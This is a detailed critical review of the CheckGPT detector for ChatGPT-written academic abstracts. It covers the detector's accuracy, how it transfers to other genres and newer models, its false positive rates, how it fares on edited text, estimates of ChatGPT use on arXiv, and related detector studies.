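Readability was the most useful of the hand-made features. The Coleman–Liau index uses word and sentence length to estimate the years of schooling needed to read a text. On this index, ChatGPT's computer science abstracts averaged 20.6 and human ones 15.4. ChatGPT also used more "-ing" verb forms, nearly twice as many as humans in the abstracts it completed. After polishing, abstracts had more determiners (words like "the" and "this") and fewer personal pronouns, but differences other than readability and "-ing" forms were slight.

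It is harder to find out what CheckGPT itself responds to. Liu and colleagues tried two standard methods. Integrated gradients starts from a neutral input, moves in small steps towards the real text, and adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along the way. Shapley values measure how much altering a word or sentence changes the output, averaged over many combinations of the other words or sentences.

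When applied to single words, these methods identified verbs such as "explore", "aim" and "examine" and connectives such as "However", "Overall" and "Ultimately" as signs of ChatGPT. In one example, the words that contributed most to a human-written verdict were "on" and "data". The team called the word-level findings relatively "uninformative".

Whole sentences were more revealing. ChatGPT often opens an abstract by stating what the paper does and closes it by summarizing the contribution, a pattern the team attributes to the way it writes chat answers. Polishing can introduce the same pattern. In the team's example, the human abstract begins by defining computational law, while ChatGPT's polished copy begins "This paper discusses". But the team worked from a handful of examples and doesn't report how often such sentences determine CheckGPT's result. An author whom CheckGPT flagged would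 get a probability and perhaps a highlighted sentence, neither of which would help much in an appeal.

The team also took the vectors from just before CheckGPT's last layer for 2,000 computer science abstracts of each kind and plotted them in three dimensions. Abstracts written by ChatGPT formed a tight cluster, which suggests a very uniform style. The polished ones were mixed in with the human ones. Since CheckGPT separates polished abstracts from human ones almost perfectly, the difference must have been lost when the vectors were reduced to three dimensions.

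### ChatGPT on arXiv in 2023

Liu and colleagues ran CheckGPT on real arXiv abstracts twice to estimate how many authors were using ChatGPT. The first run used 1,000 abstracts from each month between June 2022 and May 2023, and CheckGPT flagged 14.02% of those from May 2023. The second run used about 450,000 computer science abstracts from 2016 to 2023, excluding those already in GPABench2. The share flagged peaked at 26.1% in December 2023.

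Nearly every abstract that CheckGPT flagged from the months before ChatGPT's release must be a false positive. The first version flagged 2.8% to 3.7% of abstracts from before November 2022, several times the 0.7% of human abstracts it wrongly flagged in the benchmark test. Liu and colleagues suggest that arXiv's wider range of subjects partly explains the higher rate, and that a few authors may already have used GPT-3. In the months before GPT-3 came out, the second version flagged between 0.23% and 1.66% of each month's computer science abstracts, averaging 1.12%, which is close to its rate on the benchmark. None of these abstracts were in its training data, so this is good evidence that its low false positive rate does not depend on overlap between training and test texts, at least in computer science.

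The average rose slightly to 1.78% between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, then climbed steeply from December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. A gradual change in how people write would not produce such a sudden rise.

One can correct the peaks for CheckGPT's known errors:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Correcting for a false positive rate of about 3.3% and a true positive rate of 99% lowers the May 2023 figure from 14.02% to about 11%. For December, a false positive rate of 1.8% and a true positive rate of 99.8% lower the figure from 26.1% to about 25%. The May figure is also uncertain by roughly two percentage points either way because of sampling.

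The two surveys do not agree well, however. In the second, the average for the whole period after ChatGPT's release was 7.83%. If each month counts equally, the twelve months before December's 26.1% averaged only 6.3%. If the share had already been 14% in May and stayed at least that high, those months would have averaged above 8%. The second survey's estimate for May 2023 must therefore have been lower than the first's, even though the second covers only computer scientists, who probably adopted ChatGPT sooner than most. The first version's extra false positives explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

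The correction also assumes that CheckGPT detects real use as reliably as it detects ChatGPT's unedited output. ChatGPT's text is harder to detect after an author revises it, which would make the estimates too low. The estimates also include abstracts that people wrote and ChatGPT only polished, if it changed them enough to trigger a flag. The four-label detector could have separated these from abstracts that ChatGPT composed, but the team did not report that breakdown for arXiv.

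## Tests on unfamiliar text, edited text and newer models

CheckGPT scored around 99% on abstracts from the same collection as its training texts. Liu and colleagues also tested how well it works on tasks, prompts, genres and models outside its training.

### From one kind of abstract to another

The team tested nine detectors, one for each combination of task and discipline, on each other's test texts. Within the same task, changing the discipline hardly affected performance, and F1 never fell below 0.978. Changing the task sometimes had a large effect, as shown by the F1 scores of all nine detectors on polished computer science abstracts.

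| Task in training | Trained on computer science | Trained on physics | Trained on humanities and social sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 0.470 | 0.586 | 0.430 |
| Completed | 0.934 | 0.969 | 0.874 |
| Polished | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.987 |

All three detectors trained on written abstracts scored below 0.667, the F1 of a program that flags every abstract. In the first version of their paper, Liu and colleagues remark that detectors facing an unfamiliar task still correctly classified nearly all human abstracts, so almost all their errors were ChatGPT abstracts they failed to flag. If the same holds here, F1 = 2t/(1 + t), where t is the true positive rate, and an F1 of 0.43 means the detector caught only about 27% of the polished abstracts.

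In the opposite direction, detectors trained on polished abstracts scored at least 0.978 on written and completed ones. This makes sense because abstracts written from a title differ from human ones in so many obvious ways that a detector can get nearly all of them right without learning the fainter signs that polishing leaves. A detector trained on polished text has to learn those fainter signs, which ChatGPT leaves in everything it writes. Retraining just the last layer on 5% of the new task's data brought every score to 0.97 or higher.

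Training on several prompts also seems to help. In the first version, a detector trained on only one polishing prompt caught between 90.1% and 97.4% of the abstracts polished with five other prompts. In the second version, detectors trained on three of the four prompts and tested on the fourth caught at least 97.7% in every task and discipline. On the ten more elaborate prompting techniques, detectors trained on all four prompts caught at least 97.75%, while those trained on Prompt 1 alone caught as little as 90.8%.

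### Other kinds of writing

There is little evidence on how well CheckGPT works on other parts of a research paper. ChatGPT wrote 90,000 introductions, background sections and conclusions from paper titles, and CheckGPT detected at least 99.98% of them in every discipline. But because of copyright, the team collected no human-written sections, so this test gives no false positive rate. Text written from a title is also the easiest kind to detect.

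The tests on other genres included human texts: introductions to Wikipedia articles, BBC news from 2004 and 2005, and two sets of student essays, one arguing about computers and the other telling stories about patience. ChatGPT wrote, completed and polished texts of each kind. The team tested CheckGPT on these genres without any tuning.

| Kind of text | Written texts caught | Completed texts caught | Polished texts caught | Human texts passed (writing and polishing tasks) | Human texts passed (completion task) |
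|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia introductions | 100% | 99.86% | 98.13% | 81.13% | 96.50% |
| BBC news | 100% | 99.43% | 90.72% | 99.86% | 99.93% |
| Essays on computers | 91.09% | 97.13% | 86.82% | 100% | 100% |
| Stories about patience | 83.36% | 68.82% | 79.09% | 99.92% | 99.77% |

On essays and news, CheckGPT's errors were mostly failures to detect ChatGPT's text, and it almost never flagged human writing. On Wikipedia, it caught nearly all of ChatGPT's text but correctly passed only 81.13% of human introductions, wrongly flagging almost one in five. The team reports the same 81.13% for both the writing and the polishing task. The two tasks have identical pass rates for human text in all four genres, so the team probably ran a single detector on the same human texts and listed the result twice.

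The first version, which used a separate detector for each task, had done better on Wikipedia, with 99.63% accuracy in the writing task, but much worse on BBC news, with 79.66%. A detector trained only on abstracts from the writing task rarely flags borderline text, so it seldom mislabels Wikipedia's human-written articles but misses a lot of ChatGPT's news. The second version's detector appears to flag text more readily, and neither detector works well for every genre.

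A little tuning fixed most of these problems. The team retrained CheckGPT's last layer on 50 human and 50 ChatGPT texts from the new genre. Detection rose to at least 99.8% on both sets of essays and to 97.5% on polished news, but it improved less on Wikipedia. In the polishing task there, CheckGPT now correctly classified 93.85% of the human introductions, which means it still wrongly flagged about 6% of them. It caught 94.08% of the polished introductions, down from 98.13% before the tuning.

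Liu and colleagues also tested CheckGPT on 15 datasets published by other researchers. Without tuning, it scored above 0.95 on nine of them, including student essays, peer reviews and answers to medical questions. It scored 0.767 on wikiHow manuals, which are informal and full of commands. It scored only 0.398 and 0.407 on two sets of short answers, many of which were just one or two words long and so had hardly any style to detect.

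Tuning the last layer on 150 texts raised these two scores to 0.938 and 0.949, and retraining the whole classifier on the full training sets raised both to 1.000. A perfect score on answers this short is suspicious. People may have answered in a word or two and ChatGPT in whole sentences, in which case the retrained classifier could have relied on length. The team does not examine this possibility.

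The team compared 39 sets of text to see what makes a genre easy or hard for CheckGPT. The detector transferred best to complex prose with long words and many adjectives and plural nouns. It did worse on text with many quotations and particles (small words such as "up" in "give up"), which are common in conversation. This fits the results on essays and manuals, though the Wikipedia result shows that formal prose can also be hard.

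### How many flags are right

The rarer ChatGPT's text is among the submissions, the smaller the share of a detector's flags that are correct. If p is the share of texts that come from ChatGPT, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The table applies CheckGPT's rates on polished text to a hypothetical set of 1,000 texts, 100 of which ChatGPT polished. The rates for abstracts come from the detector for all tasks, prompts and disciplines.

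| Kind of text | True positive rate | True negative rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science abstracts | 99.6% | 99.2% | 100 | 8 | 93% |
| BBC news, no tuning | 90.7% | 99.9% | 91 | 1 | 99% |
| Wikipedia, no tuning | 98.1% | 81.1% | 98 | 170 | 37% |
| Wikipedia, after tuning | 94.1% | 93.9% | 94 | 55 | 63% |

CheckGPT catches 98% of the polished texts among Wikipedia introductions, but nearly two in three of its flags there would be wrong. On news, it misses more polished texts, but its flags are almost always right. A detector's true negative rate on the relevant kind of text is therefore the first figure to check before acting on its flags.

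Even on abstracts, CheckGPT's flags are less reliable than they seem if ChatGPT polished few of them. If it polished only 10 of 1,000 abstracts, CheckGPT would still wrongly flag about 8 human ones, and only a little over half of its flags would be right.

### Edited text

Authors often revise ChatGPT's output. To simulate this, Liu and colleagues altered ChatGPT's texts automatically and then ran CheckGPT on them. The table gives the share of altered texts that CheckGPT still detected, as a range across the three disciplines and any variants the team tried.

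| Change to ChatGPT's text | Written | Completed | Polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT rephrases it | 100% | 99.98–100% | 99.95–99.99% |
| A human sentence replaces one of ChatGPT's | 99.8–100% | 95.2–99.5% | 90.5–98.4% |
| Human sentences replace two of ChatGPT's | 95.6–100% | 78.1–97.6% | 73.0–94.1% |
| Heaviest word changes | 82.0–92.6% | 82.5–88.5% | 70.5–84.2% |

Having ChatGPT rephrase its own text did not lower detection, presumably because this only adds more of its style. Replacing one sentence lowered detection only slightly, which suggests that CheckGPT does not depend on a single telltale opening or closing line. Replacing two sentences, a quarter to a third of an abstract, lowered detection to 73% in the worst case, which was polished abstracts in the humanities and social sciences. The heaviest word changes lowered detection the most overall, to 83.1% on average and 70.45%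 for polished computer science abstracts, the lowest result.

The team's conclusion that CheckGPT is "highly robust" to human editing is fair for rephrasing and single sentences, but too generous for heavier changes. Before editing, CheckGPT missed about one ChatGPT text in 500. After the heaviest word changes, it missed one in six, and nearly three in ten of the polished computer science abstracts. These changes were also mechanical, and nobody revised the text for meaning, so the test does not cover an author who thoroughly rewrites a ChatGPT draft.

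CheckGPT's makers set out to detect ChatGPT's unedited output and did not train the detector on edited text. They warned in the first version of the paper that editing by knowledgeable users "may present a significant challenge". Some of the misses are also debatable, because a polished abstract with two of its original sentences restored is mostly a human author's work. The dispute over how to label polished text applies even more to these abstracts.

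Editing makes an unflagged result less reliable but hardly changes the reliability of a flag. If the detector caught 83.1% of the ChatGPT texts in the same 1,000 abstracts and its false positive rate stayed the same, about 92% of flags would still be correct, but it would miss about 17 of the 100 ChatGPT texts. Deliberate evasion is a separate research field, and people who try to evade detection can lower detection rates further.

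### GPT-4 and the updates of 2023

All of CheckGPT's training text came from GPT-3.5. To test a newer model, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write, complete and polish abstracts, 2,000 for each task, with the same prompts as before. CheckGPT caught 99.95% of the written abstracts, 96.90% of the completed ones and 96.15% of the polished ones. These are good results, but its miss rate on polished abstracts was about ten times as high as with GPT-3.5 (3.85%, compared with 0.24% to 0.42%).

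OpenAI also kept updating ChatGPT. The team tested a version of CheckGPT, trained on GPABenchmark, on a published collection of ChatGPT's answers to the same questions each month from March to December 2023. Detection stayed high in all ten months and rose in June in every subject, perhaps because an update had made ChatGPT's style more uniform.

CheckGPT was weaker on one set of general-knowledge questions, where ChatGPT had started giving shorter answers. Its answers averaged 133 tokens in December 2022, 71 in March 2023 and 98 in December 2023, and detection improved as the answers got longer. An update can therefore affect a detector just by changing how much the model writes.

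The team's statement that it collected the training data before March 2023 cannot be quite right, because OpenAI opened gpt-3.5-turbo to programmers only on 1 March and generating the texts took about eight weeks. The first month or two of the test probably overlap with the training period, which leaves about eight months of answers from after that period.

Liu and colleagues do not claim that CheckGPT transfers to models from other companies, although they tested it on text from 11 such models, including LLaMA, Vicuna and Cohere's model. They describe this as a test without tuning, but the results columns are labelled as tuned, either in the last layer or throughout the classifier. With only the last layer tuned, average F1 ranged from 0.758 to 0.987 over nine sets of text, and the lowest score for any one model was 0.656. Retraining the whole classifier raised all the averages to at least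 0.965. If the labels are right, CheckGPT needs more than last-layer tuning to work well on some of these models, and its untuned performance on them is unknown.

### Independent tests of similar detectors

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* that detectors trained on examples can fail when conditions such as the prompt, text length, topic or type of writing task change. Later studies measured some of these effects for academic writing and newer models.

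*On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) introduced MGT-Academic, the collection closest to the Kansas work, with 749,000 human and machine texts. Its first author, Yule Liu, was not part of the Kansas project. The human texts come from arXiv papers, old books and Wikipedia, and five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, polished them. The prompt for arXiv papers is almost word for word the fourth polishing prompt of GPABench2, so the task is nearly the same, though the texts are sections of papers rather than abstracts.

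Yule Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, the language model that CheckGPT uses in frozen form, but did not test CheckGPT itself. Like CheckGPT, the fine-tuned RoBERTa worked well across fields. A detector trained in one field scored at least 0.959 in the others, except that one trained in the humanities scored 0.907 on GPT-3.5 text in science and engineering.

A RoBERTa detector trained on any one of the four models other than GPT-3.5 scored at least 0.982 on the other three. When trained on GPT-3.5, it scored only 0.879 on GPT-4o mini and between 0.910 and 0.938 on the remaining three. DistilBERT, a smaller language model, scored far lower after training on GPT-3.5, between 0.552 and 0.673 on the other four models. CheckGPT was also trained only on GPT-3.5 text, which is a reason to expect it to lose accuracy on later models. The size of the loss is hard to predict because the two RoBERTa-based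 designs differ and CheckGPT was trained on far more text.

In *EvoBench*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) study how model updates affect detection. Their test set, also called EvoBench, contains texts from 29 versions of seven model families. They ran 14 detectors on it, not including CheckGPT, and measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

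An update's effect on detection can be hard to predict, as two of the detectors show. Fast-DetectGPT measures how predictable a text's words are to a language model, while RADAR is a trained detector, which makes it more similar to CheckGPT. When Anthropic replaced Claude 3 Haiku with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Fast-DetectGPT's average fell from 0.91 to 0.65, while RADAR's fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. On academic writing alone, Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.94 to 0.46, slightly worse than chance, while RADAR rose from 0.67 to 0.82.

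Yu and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that all 14 detectors struggle as models evolve. Both detectors did slightly better on Qwen 2.5 than on Qwen 1.5, for example, and RADAR's average change over all the families was a small improvement. No detector was stable everywhere, though. Adding text from a family's first version to the training data helped one trained detector with later versions, by about 0.05 for GPT-4 but only about 0.01 for GPT-4o.

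A high score on familiar text can also hide a bad false positive rate. In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) trained detectors on a collection of texts from six domains and 11 large language models, most of which had human examples to imitate. They trained some with cross-entropy, the kind of loss CheckGPT uses, and others with a method that rewards ranking machine texts above human ones. On the collection's own student essays, the best cross-entropy detector did slightly better.

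Thorat and Caines then simulated a real deployment with student essays from other sources. At its best setting, the cross-entropy detector caught 85.72% of the AI essays but wrongly flagged 91.41% of the human ones. The ranking-based detector caught 84.16% of the AI essays and wrongly flagged 0.66% of the human ones.

These figures are for classifiers that Thorat and Caines built, and do not directly apply to CheckGPT. CheckGPT was trained with cross-entropy loss, yet it correctly identified at least 99.77% of the human student essays in the Kansas team's test, so this loss alone does not make a detector fail. A university should test any detector on its own students' past essays before using it, because the published score would not have revealed this failure.

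A brief search found no rerun of CheckGPT, or of the GPABench2 tests, on models from 2025 or 2026. The Kansas team's tests cover only models from 2023 or earlier. Epoch AI's 2026 results show that commercial detectors can still detect text from much newer models, but those detectors have been updated. Pangram's makers, for instance, look for texts that confuse their detector and retrain it on them. CheckGPT's classifier is small, so retraining it this way would take little compute, but someone would have to collect text from current models and recent abstracts that people wrote and edited without a chatbot.
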